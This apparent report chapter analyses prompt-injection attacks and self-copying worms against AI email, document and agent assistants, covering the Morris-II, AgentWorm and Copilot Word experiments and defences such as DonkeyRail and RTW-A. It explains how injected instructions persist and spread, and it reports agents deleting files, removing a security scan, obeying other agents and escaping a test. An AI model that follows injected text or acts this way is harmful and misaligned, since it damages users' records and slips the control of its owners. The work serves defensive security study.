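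In the test, GPT-Red places malicious instructions in third-party content to try to make an agent go beyond what its user asked for. The scenarios probably come from the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, which involved agents that handle outside material such as emails, documents and code repositories. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on those scenarios and report a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6, which is consistent with the card's figure of 3.77%. They tested the model without the other safeguards of a finished product, which they say inflates the attacker's success.

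OpenAI averages the score over every query the attacker sends, so a score of 97.13% does not mean that the model is safe in 97.13% of scenarios. An attacker who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has a success rate of only 10%, but has still broken into that scenario.

For a firm that receives many hostile messages, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the average. If GPT-6 Sol fails on 2.87% of them and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in 100 is

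1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

| Model | Resistance per attempt | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 3.77% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% | 2.87% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 0.21% | 19% |

Astra's figure is much better, but at 1,000 hostile messages its chance of at least one failure would be 88%.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If a criminal sends the same email 100 times and the model resists the first copy, it will probably resist most of the others, so the true chance of a failure is lower than the formula gives. VentureBeat's figures for an Anthropic model from February 2026 show this effect. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the share of successful break-ins reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level by about the eighth. But when firms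 share a model, an email that deceives one firm's assistant may well deceive the others.

An attacker who learns from each failure, however, raises the risk. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker succeeded more often when it used its queries to refine its attack than when it used the same number on separate attempts. GPT-Red can watch the defender's response. A criminal usually learns less, but a reply from the buyer's assistant might reveal something.

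The result also depends on who designs the test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, tried 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards on. It estimated an 8.5% chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate in OpenAI's own test, 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of at least one success.

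In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task found a message board where what appeared to be other agents encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-6 Sol carried out an unauthorized action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so 11% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The result is still relevant because the buyer's assistant would read messages from other agents all day.

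The most encouraging result comes from a test that closely resembles a business inbox. OpenAI sent 16,600 attack emails, mixed with about twice as many harmless ones, to "dots", its always-on agents that run on Astra. The attacks tried to make the agents disclose information, forward mail or divert payments, and none succeeded. But the emails arrived in 100 runs, and attacks within a run may succeed or fail together. If we count runs instead of emails, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of runs.

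### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Willison describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody succeeded. If each attempt had even a 0.1% chance of working, about six successes would have been expected. This result gives some support to the hope that training will eventually be enough to stop such attacks. Willison thinks training has made them much harder, but he still advises against deploying an assistant where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

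OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar case by comparing prompt injection with social engineering, in which a criminal deceives a person instead of breaking into a machine. The most effective attacks now read more like plausible business correspondence than commands. OpenAI describes one from 2025 that worked in half of its tests. A filter that classifies incoming text as safe or malicious usually misses such a message, because the filter has to recognize a lie, often without knowing the circumstances.

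OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and some of them will succeed. The employer trains the worker to be careful, but also uses software to limit the size of refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and applying the same ones to the agent.

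The argument for relying more on training is that limits also stop legitimate work. An assistant that has to ask before every action saves little time, and a model with good judgement could safely have more freedom. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though it adds that this will not always be feasible or cost-effective. Price matters for routine mail, and on the reported figures, a firm that chooses GPT-6 Sol over Astra to save money accepts a failure rate almost 14 times as high.

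Limiting an assistant's permissions also provides a certainty that training cannot. If the buyer's assistant has no permission to change bank details, no email can make it change them, and the buyer can be sure of that without knowing the model's failure rate. Training is most useful for the actions the buyer has to allow, where it makes mistakes rarer but does not limit the damage one mistake can do.

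OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT. A safeguard called Safe Url detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm the transfer after showing them the information or blocks it. This arrangement would not be enough for the buyer, because nobody is watching when its assistant handles the mail at night and a request for confirmation would have to wait until morning. A safeguard against leaks would also let the assistant enter a false delivery date, since doing so leaks nothing. The buyer would need a separate rule for that action, such as holding any new delivery date until the carrier's tracking record or an employee at the supplier confirms it. Some designs go further and keep outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

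## The Morris-II experiment: a prompt that copies itself through email

In the attacks on assistants described so far, the damage stops at the first firm whose assistant reads the message. A self-propagating prompt can spread further because it is an injected instruction that also makes the assistant reproduce it in what it sends or saves. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one and measured how well it spread among email assistants. A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, and they named theirs Morris-II after the one a Cornell student released on the early internet in 1988.

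Research on self-copying prompts largely begins with this study, which exists in several versions. The first, from March 2024, used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes a second method from that version, in which an instruction inside an image made an assistant forward the image to other people. The measurements below come from the January 2025 revision, which used only text and relied mainly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so its percentages are not estimates for the assistants firms use now.

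### Four conditions for spread

Morris-II does not need a programming error in the email software. It needs four events, each of which is a normal part of an email assistant's work. Suppose an intruder has put the instruction in the supplier's email to the buyer:

1. The buyer's assistant stores the email among the messages it can search.
2. When the assistant later drafts another email, it retrieves the supplier's email as background.
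3. The model reproduces the instruction in its draft.
4. The draft goes to the customer, whose own assistant stores it.

The last event at the buyer is also the first at the customer, so the cycle can repeat there. If the buyer's assistant fails to retrieve or reproduce the instruction, that draft is harmless. But the supplier's email stays in storage, and the assistant may retrieve it for the next draft.

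In the main experiments, the instruction also made the assistant collect private details from the other retrieved emails and add them to the draft. The details went to the draft's recipient rather than the attacker, because the model wrote only the text and the email software set the recipient. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing the victims. A firm could still be harmed if, for example, the buyer's assistant told the customer what the buyer pays the supplier for each part.

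The researchers call the worm "zero-click", like EchoLeak, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in some of the workflows a person still has to send the draft. That person could notice the problem, since the draft contains both the copied instruction and the private details. Cohen and colleagues accept that an attacker could hide the instruction, though the leaked details would remain visible. This is little help to the buyer, because nobody there reads the assistant's messages before they go out.

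### Twenty mailboxes and 3,000 drafts

The researchers wrote their own email assistant and filled its mailboxes with real emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They used 50 received and 50 sent emails from each of 20 randomly chosen employees. They added the hostile email to every mailbox, so the experiment assumed that the first of the four conditions was met.

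The assistant wrote a new email from a subject line, expanded a short draft, or replied to an incoming message. With 50 emails for each employee and each of these three methods, there were 3,000 runs.

For each run, the researchers recorded whether the assistant retrieved the hostile email, whether its output contained an exact copy of the instruction, and whether that output leaked anything private. They multiplied the three success rates to get a combined rate. The copying test was strict, so one changed word counted as a failure even if the altered instruction would still have worked. Only one private item had to appear for the output to count as a leak.

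Some of the leaked information was false. In a separate test that asked only for email addresses, with 10 emails in the context, 26% of the addresses in the output did not appear in any of those emails. With 100 emails, the share rose to 37%. The model often made up a plausible address from a person's name.

### Why retrieval limited the rate

With 20 emails in the context, the combined success rate was about 20% for replies and for expanded drafts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new mailbox about once in every five emails. This is an average. If each email has an independent 20% chance of carrying a copy, the chance of at least one copy in five emails is

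1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

New emails written from a subject line did worse because the few words in a subject line seldom matched the hostile email closely enough for the search to select it.

Retrieval also seems to have limited the other two ways of drafting. Each search picked 20 of 100 emails, so a random selection would have included the hostile email 20% of the time. In the hop test below, the model nearly always copied the instruction when it saw it, so the search probably retrieved the hostile email only about as often as chance would. A separate retrieval test supports this. When the assistant retrieved 70% of a mailbox, the results included the hostile email between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the harmless text at the start of that email, compared with 70% for a random selection. The choice of software for comparing meanings also made a large difference.

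The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to a working mailbox. If the buyer's assistant selected 20 emails at random from 10,000, each email would be included only 0.2% of the time. But a real search selects relevant messages, and the supplier's email about a delayed order is relevant when the assistant writes to the customer about that order. We cannot tell from the Enron experiment which effect would be larger.

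### Twenty hops in a row

A second experiment tested whether the instruction could survive repeated copying. The researchers put the 20 employees in a random order and had the assistant write an email for the first, with the hostile email in its context. They treated the output as a message to the second employee, included it in the context for the second employee's email, and continued this way through all 20. They did this for 50 different orders, which gave 1,000 runs.

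The output contained both the exact instruction and some private information more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on how many emails the model read at once.

The decline sped up after the first ten hops. To stay above 90% for those ten, the chain could fail at no more than about 1% of hops. In the worst case, the rate then fell from 90% to 40% over the next ten, which means about 8% of hops failed. The researchers attribute the decline to random variation in the model's output, but variation that was equally likely at every hop would have produced a steadier fall. Perhaps small changes accumulated, or the message became harder to copy as it grew. Some of the failures may also have been altered copies that still worked, since the test counted only exact matches.

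With 10 emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was still near 100% at the 20th hop, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's had fallen to 64%. If Gemini's failure rate was constant, it succeeded 97.8% of the time at each hop, so even the weaker result was very favourable to the worm. Copying a long passage exactly tests accuracy as well as obedience, and a model that makes more mistakes may break the chain by accident, so Claude's higher score does not mean that it was generally less secure.

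These rates assume successful retrieval, because the researchers placed the hostile email in the context at every hop. In the machine-parts example, the instruction needs two hops to get from the supplier's assistant to the customer's. If it had a 20% chance of surviving each hop, as in the 3,000 runs, it would survive a given pair of emails 4% of the time. But the buyer sends many emails, and each gives a stored instruction another chance. Both the volume of email and the success rate affect how fast the number of compromised assistants grows.

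### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues also designed a defence called the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. They wanted a check that used little enough computation to run on every draft, so they ruled out having a second language model review each one. They also considered storing mail only from known senders. That would give the assistant less text to draw on, and it would not stop an intruder at the supplier, because the supplier is a known sender.

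The Virtual Donkey relies on the fact that a self-propagating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output. After the model writes a draft, the guard compares it with every email the model read, using three standard measures of textual overlap. BLEU looks for shared sequences of words. METEOR also gives credit for partial matches, such as different forms of the same word. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. The guard keeps the highest score on each measure and combines them:

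p = σ(b + w₁·BLEU + w₂·ROUGE-L + w₃·METEOR).

The researchers fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to example emails. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If *p* reaches a chosen threshold, the guard warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft. An assistant that sends mail without supervision would have to hold the draft until an employee looked at it.

To train and test the guard, the researchers generated 10,000 emails from 100 Enron mailboxes, half of them with the hostile email in the context. They trained the guard on 70% of the emails and tested it on the rest. It caught every hostile output (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 0.015).

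A rate of 1.5% can still create a lot of work. If a firm's assistants draft 10,000 legitimate emails a day, the guard will raise about

10,000 × 0.015 = 150

false alarms. If there is also one real copy that day, 150 of the 151 alarms will be false, and employees who see so many false alarms may start to approve held drafts without reading them.

### The guard on unfamiliar mail

The 1.5% figure also depends on a favourably chosen threshold. At the default setting, the guard flagged 2.8% of harmless emails. The researchers then found the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms while still catching every hostile output in the test. A firm installing the guard would not know that threshold for its own mail.

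The researchers repeated the test with other instructions and with another organization's mail, Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as US Secretary of State. The last column gives the share of harmless emails the guard would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch every hostile output.

| Test | Hostile outputs caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when catching every hostile output |
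|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, original instruction | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Enron mail, phishing instruction | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Enron mail, 20 other attack wordings | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton mail, original instruction | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the guard worked well on Enron emails with new instructions, but much less well on emails from a different organization. On the Clinton emails, it missed about one hostile output in 16 and flagged 12.3% of the harmless ones, which would mean 1,230 false alarms a day for the firm with 10,000 emails. Cohen and colleagues describe the guard as robust to a different set of emails, but a firm that relied on the Enron figures would badly underestimate the guard's errors if its mail resembled Clinton's.

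Cohen, Bitton and Nassi renamed the guard DonkeyRail for the version of the study they presented at a computer security conference in 2025. *Here Comes the AI Worm* reports that DonkeyRail again caught every hostile output and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. It delayed each email by 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds, which is short enough that speed is not an obstacle to using it.

### Legitimate quotes and reworded copies

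Text overlap is only indirect evidence of an attack. People often have good reasons to repeat an earlier email, and a reworded instruction can still work. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail on both problems with two current OpenAI models.

For the hostile messages, Xiao used a harmless instruction to do a small sum and pass the instruction on. The first assistant's output went to a second assistant, whose output went to a third. Xiao counted the first output as a working copy only if both later assistants did the sum correctly with new numbers, so they could not succeed by repeating an old answer. GPT-6 Luna produced working copies in 19 of 72 trials, and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19, including one to which it gave a probability of only 1.3%.

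Xiao also had each model write 192 legitimate replies, some of which had to quote an earlier message or reuse a template. DonkeyRail wrongly flagged 70 of Luna's replies and 98 of Sol's, nearly all for permitted copying. It flagged every reply that correctly quoted the message or reused the template in full, but it rarely flagged a paraphrase and never flagged an ordinary acknowledgement.

Half of these replies involved copying, so the overall false-alarm rates do not apply to ordinary office mail. But business emails often quote text exactly, because a buyer who passes on a part number or delivery terms should not paraphrase them. DonkeyRail flagged 77% of Luna's replies to requests to quote text. If a tenth of a firm's 10,000 daily emails were similar, the guard would raise about 770 false alarms a day from those alone.

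Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Xiao raised it until DonkeyRail flagged none of a separate set of Luna's legitimate replies. At that setting, DonkeyRail still flagged 15 of the 192 test replies, which used new templates, and caught only one of the 19 working copies. Xiao also found a calculation error in the published accuracy figures for all 21 configurations of DonkeyRail. Correcting it changes the main version's false-positive rate only slightly, from 2.2% to 1.9%.

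Suppose the buyer's assistant emails the supplier's price to the customer. One contract may allow that and another may forbid it, even though the emails are identical. Xiao proves that a classifier cannot judge both cases correctly from the text alone. It also needs the firm's rules.

An attacker who knows about the guard can also try to evade it. Cohen and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they say the guard makes attacks harder but does not completely prevent them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites the guard's near-perfect score as a non-adaptive result, meaning that the attacker did not adjust to the defence. The survey warns that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had appeared successful.

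### One company's mail

All the mailboxes in the spreading experiments came from Enron, and every employee used the same assistant. When the researchers compared models, they changed the model for everyone at once, so an instruction never had to pass from one model to a different one. Their code also passed each output directly to the next employee instead of sending it through a real mail system, with no spam filter or other company's security software in between.

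The instruction also could not control who received it. In the hop test, the random order of employees determined the next recipient. In real use, an instruction stored at the buyer would reach the customer only if the buyer's assistant retrieved it while writing to the customer. If the assistant retrieved it while writing to a colleague, the copy would stay inside the firm.

The researchers therefore did not test whether the prompt could spread from one firm to another. It is reasonable to infer that it could, because none of the four conditions requires the sender and the recipient to have the same employer. But the success rates could be quite different when the two firms use different models, store different mail and search it in different ways.

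Later work has targeted commercial products as well as the purpose-built assistant. Cohen and colleagues released a demonstration of the full attack on Google's Gemini Workspace with the conference version of their paper. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports self-copying instructions in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. These cases make it harder to dismiss the original result as a product of the researchers' own software, but they do not establish how often an instruction would pass from one firm to another.

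## Self-copying instructions in later agents, shared documents and laboratory tests

The Morris-II experiment left open whether a self-propagating prompt could work in software that people already use, and whether it could pass between different kinds of assistant. Work published in 2026 partly answers both questions. Two academic teams spread instructions among popular open-source agents in their laboratories, and a data scientist did the same with documents in Microsoft Word. OpenAI found that its own models would copy an instruction into simulated emails, files and chat messages.

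### A worm among OpenClaw agents

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. It connects to more than 50 messaging platforms and can run commands, browse the web and manage files. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-propagating prompt for these agents in *AgentWorm* and tested it on an isolated private network. The test agents ran the same code as those in everyday use.

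The attacker in this test is an ordinary member of a group chat with the agents. He has no access to their files and can't read anyone's private messages. OpenClaw's users often put their agents in chats with other people and other people's agents, and the model reads everyone's messages in the same context as its owner's instructions.

AgentWorm differs from Morris-II mainly in where the instruction is stored. The Morris-II instruction sat in an Enron mailbox and had an effect only when a search retrieved it. In AgentWorm, the agent saves the instruction in its own settings, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The instruction is therefore always in the context, so its spread no longer depends on retrieval, and restarting the agent does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if the instruction stayed in its settings, took effect at the next start,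 and spread to other agents without further help from the attacker.

OpenClaw gives the most authority to these settings, less to add-ons, and least to the agent's notes from earlier work. But nothing enforces the ranking, so text that arrives with little authority can end up in the settings, where the model treats it like the owner's rules. An infected agent then keeps misusing its authority until somebody cleans its settings, whereas Hardy's compiler did so once for each bad file name.

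The researchers combined five language models with three ways of carrying the instruction and three kinds of harm. They ran 2,250 trials, or 50 for each of the 45 combinations if divided evenly. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, but success rates differed widely between models, so the average is a poor prediction for any one of them. The published attack also allows repeated attempts on the same agent, so a single message may succeed less often.

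The instruction travelled in chat messages, on web pages, or in add-ons from OpenClaw's public marketplace. Add-ons worked best, with a success rate of 82%, and none of the five models reliably resisted them. If each carrier had the same number of trials, the other two must have averaged

(3 × 63 − 82) / 2 ≈ 54%.

The marketplace automatically scans add-ons for malware but does not require a person to review them before release, and an installed add-on has all the agent's privileges. A buyer can easily avoid this risk by removing its assistant's permission to install software, since the assistant has no reason to install anything a supplier's assistant recommends.

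The instruction spread up to five hops. Chains broke mainly because models had to write the instruction out again and gradually changed its meaning. The same drift may explain the late decline in the Enron test. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier attacks as limited to a single hop, which understates the results for Morris-II, whose instruction often survived 20 hops under easier conditions.

For the two hops from the supplier's assistant to the customer's, a 63% chance at each would give

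0.63² ≈ 0.40.

At 20% per hop, the equivalent figure for Morris-II was 4%. The comparison is rough because one rate is for emails and the other for trials on an agent, but it shows how much more often an instruction spreads when it doesn't depend on a search.

OpenClaw includes a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps an agent's actions away from the rest of the computer, and turning it on stopped the attack completely. But when the researchers looked at public configurations of the software, none of the deployments they observed had enabled the controls that would break the cycle of infection. By default, OpenClaw carries out whatever action the model selects, without a second check. Many owners presumably prefer this, since they installed the agent to manage the files and accounts that a sandbox would put out of reach.

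An adapted version of the attack infected Hermes Agent, an independent framework with additional security features, at a comparable rate. This suggests that the weakness comes from a design many agents share. It is less clear how much of the result applies to the buyer's assistant, which edits order records and writes email but does not need to run commands or rewrite its own settings.

### Three hops across different frameworks

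A supplier and a buyer may well use assistants from different vendors, which could protect them if attacks needed adapting to each product. Zha and Wang (2026) tested this with three open-source frameworks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They report that an instruction made three hops between agents on different frameworks without being adapted to each one, and without anyone having to act after the first message. In the machine-parts example, three hops would take an instruction from the supplier's assistant to the customer's and then to a firm the customer deals with.

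Agents often summarize or paraphrase a message before passing it on, and AgentWorm's chains tended to break at this step. But Zha and Wang found that an instruction can survive rewriting, so firms can't count on paraphrasing to make a hostile message harmless. A guard such as DonkeyRail, which looks for copied wording, would probably miss some rewritten versions.

The study focuses on files that agents keep between sessions, such as notes, task lists and summaries of earlier conversations. Zha and Wang identified 31 places in the three frameworks where an agent could save text that the model would later read. In 26 of them, the framework put the saved text in the user's message. In the other five, it put the text in the system prompt, which holds the designers' standing rules.

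The models complied more often with instructions in the user's message than with those in the system prompt, even though developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's requests. Zha and Wang attribute this to models treating a user's message as a direct command and the system prompt more as background. If a framework loads old notes into the user's message, a supplier's sentence saved last week can appear to be a request from the buyer.

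Some agents also start work on a schedule, read their task list and act on it. An instruction saved on Friday could therefore take effect on Sunday night, when no new message has arrived and nobody is in the office.

### Reading as the dangerous step

Zha and Wang argue that when a language model makes the decisions, its ability to read can threaten records more than its ability to write, because hostile text can change what the model decides to do next. Security engineers usually worry that reading will reveal secrets and that writing will damage records. If a buyer lets its assistant read everything but change very little, anything the assistant reads can still influence the few changes it is allowed to make.

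The researchers describe the danger as a sequence of three events. In slightly simplified notation,

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃).

W is a write of outside text, or something based on it, to a file *f*. R is the model's later read of the same file, and A is a high-risk action. ≺ means "comes before", and the *t*s are the times of the three events. For instance, the buyer's assistant might save a summary of the supplier's email to its notes on Monday, read the notes on Tuesday, and then write to the customer.

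The assistant is allowed to do each of these things, so checking its permissions at each step does not expose the attack. The problem is visible only in the order of the events. Zha and Wang conclude that ordinary access control is insufficient because the attack stays within what the owner has authorized.

The same is true when several agents share the work. Zha and Wang showed that an agent with few permissions could get a more powerful one to act for it, because the second agent treated the first one's message as legitimate work. Suppose the buyer lets one assistant read suppliers' mail and a second one make payments. Limiting the first assistant does little good if the second does whatever the first one asks, so the buyer has a problem of transitive trust within its own office.

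Their defence, RTW-A, tries to break the sequence in several places. It labels text that came from outside and keeps the label when an agent saves the text. It prevents labelled text from returning to the model's context through a saved file, and it seals the settings that load automatically so that an agent cannot rewrite them. It also keeps free-form summaries out of the agent's trusted memory. An agent could instead record a new delivery date, for example, in a field that accepts only dates, which leaves no room for an instruction. When an agent has to read something from outside, RTW-A limits the high-risk actions it can take afterwards.

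Zha and Wang prove that, under these rules, no text an attacker controls can complete the sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. They also report that RTW-A stopped every attack they had demonstrated and left ordinary work unaffected. The proof is stronger evidence than results from a set of test attacks because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it applies only to software that follows the rules exactly. If the buyer's software loses the record that a summary came from a supplier's email, the guarantee does not cover that summary.

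The customer could protect itself without the buyer's labels by labelling everything that arrives from the buyer as outside text. A firm can therefore benefit from this kind of defence even if its business partners do nothing.

The buyer's assistant would probably lose more usefulness under these rules than the agents in the tests did. It reads outside mail before nearly everything it does, and if it answers an email immediately, it may not save anything between reading and replying. Most of the protection then has to come from the last rule, which limits what the assistant can do after reading. A strict version of that rule, like Willison's rule about dropping privileges, would prevent the assistant from telling the customer about a delay.

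Zha and Wang told the maintainers of all three frameworks about the problem before publishing, and withheld the frameworks' names, the affected files and the text of the attacks while the maintainers worked on fixes. They left detailed measurements for a later version and described the models' compliance only as "high" or "lower". Their three-hop chain is evidence that an instruction can cross between frameworks, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would.

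### Word documents that infect new documents

Most firms do not run OpenClaw, but many use Microsoft Word. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, described a self-copying attack on Copilot for Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on his blog, En Klype Salt.

In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. She gives it to Copilot as source material for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis lead Copilot to change some of the company's figures in the report and to copy the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, Copilot changes figures and copies the instructions again. Deleting the original analysis would not stop the spread, because the first report also contains the instructions.

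*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a hidden line could halve the numbers in a financial report. It also puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million, which indicates how many people might be exposed, though an infected document affects only those who give it to Copilot.

At each hop, an employee has to choose the document as a source, so the attack spreads only as fast as employees reuse documents in their work. Emotet also depended on people, but they had to trust an unexpected email. Here the employee uses a colleague's report for its intended purpose and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

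In Måløy's example, a document passes from one organization to another only at the beginning, when the employee downloads the analysis. But firms routinely send each other Word documents. An engineer at the buyer might draft a quotation from the supplier's infected product sheet, and the customer might then use the quotation to prepare a purchasing report. The sequence Måløy describes does not require the two documents to belong to the same company.

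Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, with videos, steps to reproduce it and the exact text he had used. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 31 and released a first mitigation, a new editing feature, three days later. On April 9, Måløy found that it stopped his original wording, but he reproduced the attack with a different task the same day and reported that too.

The second mitigation, on July 14, moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. On July 15 Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, the latest model available at the time.

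GPT-5.6's high score in OpenAI's own test does not rule out a result like Måløy's. His result suggests that upgrading the model is a weak fix when the attacker can test the upgrade the next day. The first mitigation had a similar weakness, since it blocked one wording but others still worked.

Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days before he would publish. Two extensions brought the total to 144 days, and he published on July 28 with the attack still working. He explained how the instructions spread but withheld their text. He published because "defenders cannot reduce exposure to a risk they are unaware of", and he thought silence would give firms no additional protection.

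Criminals could also learn from Måløy's post where to look, but the idea was not secret, since Cohen and colleagues had described self-copying instructions in email more than two years earlier. While firms waited for a fix, Måløy advised them to treat outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, to review any source document first, and to check the result carefully before sharing it. He warned that these steps would reduce exposure without fully solving the problem. Hidden text is easy to miss, so an employee is more likely to catch the attack by comparing the report's figures with the company's accounts.

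The day after the disclosure, Willison (2026) wrote that no mitigation covered the full class of attack and that this did not surprise him. Constantin reported on July 30 that the attack still worked. None of these accounts records a later fix.

### OpenAI's email, file and Slack tests

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Its researchers had discovered them in June using GPT-Red, the attacking model that Wallace and colleagues describe. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), they had given the attacker the extra goal of making the target repeat the attack where others could read it. The result therefore shows that an automated attacker can find a self-copying instruction when its designers ask for one, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary prompt injections start to copy themselves on their own.

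In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to reply to an email and arrange an appointment, and the agent's reply included the original email with the hostile instruction still in it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, points out that a recipient's agent could then copy the instruction again, but OpenAI's examples include no second agent. Replies often quote the message they answer, so such a copy looks much like normal email, and this resemblance also misled DonkeyRail.

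The cases involving files did more damage. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet made from a set of data and told the agent not to ask follow-up questions. A false warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The ban on follow-up questions is realistic, because an assistant that handles a firm's mail overnight has nobody to ask. In another case, an agent removed a security scan from a script that builds software.

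In the third case, an agent working in Slack read a series of messages that gradually led it away from the user's task. It eventually sent messages the user had not asked for and reposted the attack. CBINEWS calls this a multi-hop attack, but the steps were messages that a single agent read in turn, and the instruction never passed from one assistant to another.

The agents in the email and file cases used internal research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The Slack agent used GPT-5.5, which Microsoft had adopted for Copilot for Word in July. All of the tools were simulated, so the emails that agents sent were never delivered. OpenAI observed no effects outside these simulations and knew of no real attack of this kind.

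IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it published the finding because the type of attack was new, not in response to an incident. The claim of novelty needs qualifying, since Morris-II had shown the basic idea in 2024 and Måløy had just shown it in Word. The newer element is the automated attacker, which can produce many different training examples.

OpenAI has responded by adding self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues during training, so that future models encounter such attacks before release. It expects those models to resist them better. CBINEWS suggests that the training could instead teach models to carry out the same attacks less visibly, but it offers no evidence. A model would be rewarded for concealing an attack only if the automatic checks failed to detect that the attack had succeeded.

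Assistants often copy text for good reasons, so training can't simply teach a model never to repeat what it reads. Cross cites outside commentators who also doubt that training will be enough and recommend limiting which agents can write files or send messages.

### Simulation, real products and crime

None of these works reports an instruction that copied itself from one firm's AI assistant to another's, in a test or a crime. The criminals in Barracuda's phishing examples hid instructions for assistants, but those instructions did not copy themselves. A real break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved many OpenAI agents. Cross classes it separately because the agents had escaped from a test and were not following an outsider's instructions.

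The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI's finding appeared on a new website with eight other reports of its models misbehaving, and IT之家 infers that the public may have heard of only a small fraction of such incidents. A chain between firms would be especially hard to recognize. The customer would see a strange message from the buyer, and the buyer might have one from the supplier, but neither firm would normally see the other's records, so each might treat its own part as an isolated mistake.

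| Kind of evidence | Work | What carried the instruction | Hops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | OpenAI's post, as Cross reports it | Emails, files and Slack messages | None between agents | One agent copied the instruction |
| Laboratory test of a purpose-built assistant | Cohen and colleagues | Emails | 20 | 40% to 80% success at the last hop |
| Laboratory test of real agent software | Zhang and colleagues | Chat messages, web pages and add-ons | Up to 5 | 63% success overall; the sandbox stopped it |
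| Laboratory test of real agent software | Zha and Wang | Agents' stored files and shared chats | 3, across frameworks | RTW-A blocked every attack shown |
| Test on a commercial product | En Klype Salt | Word documents | From one document to the next | Still worked after two mitigations |
| Criminal use | None of these works reports a case | | | |

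## What signatures and provenance labels prove about a message

A chain of compromised assistants would be easier to recognize if every message carried reliable evidence of its origin. Several kinds of provenance signal exist or are in development. Email signatures identify the domain a message came from, content credentials describe how a file was made, delegation records name the person an agent works for, and data labels state what a reader may do with a text. All of them can be valid on a message that contains a hostile instruction, because none shows whether the recipient should follow it.

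### What the email standards check

Email's original design lets any computer put any domain name on a message. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has added three checks. All three rely on the domain name system (DNS), a public directory where domain owners publish technical records.

SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the computers that may send mail for the domain. Under Kitterman's *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (2014), the receiving server looks up the list and checks whether it includes the connecting computer. The server takes the domain name from the delivery commands that mail servers exchange, and this name can differ from the one in the From address that a reader sees. A pass means the owner has authorized that computer to send mail for that domain, but SPF doesn't examine the text of the message.

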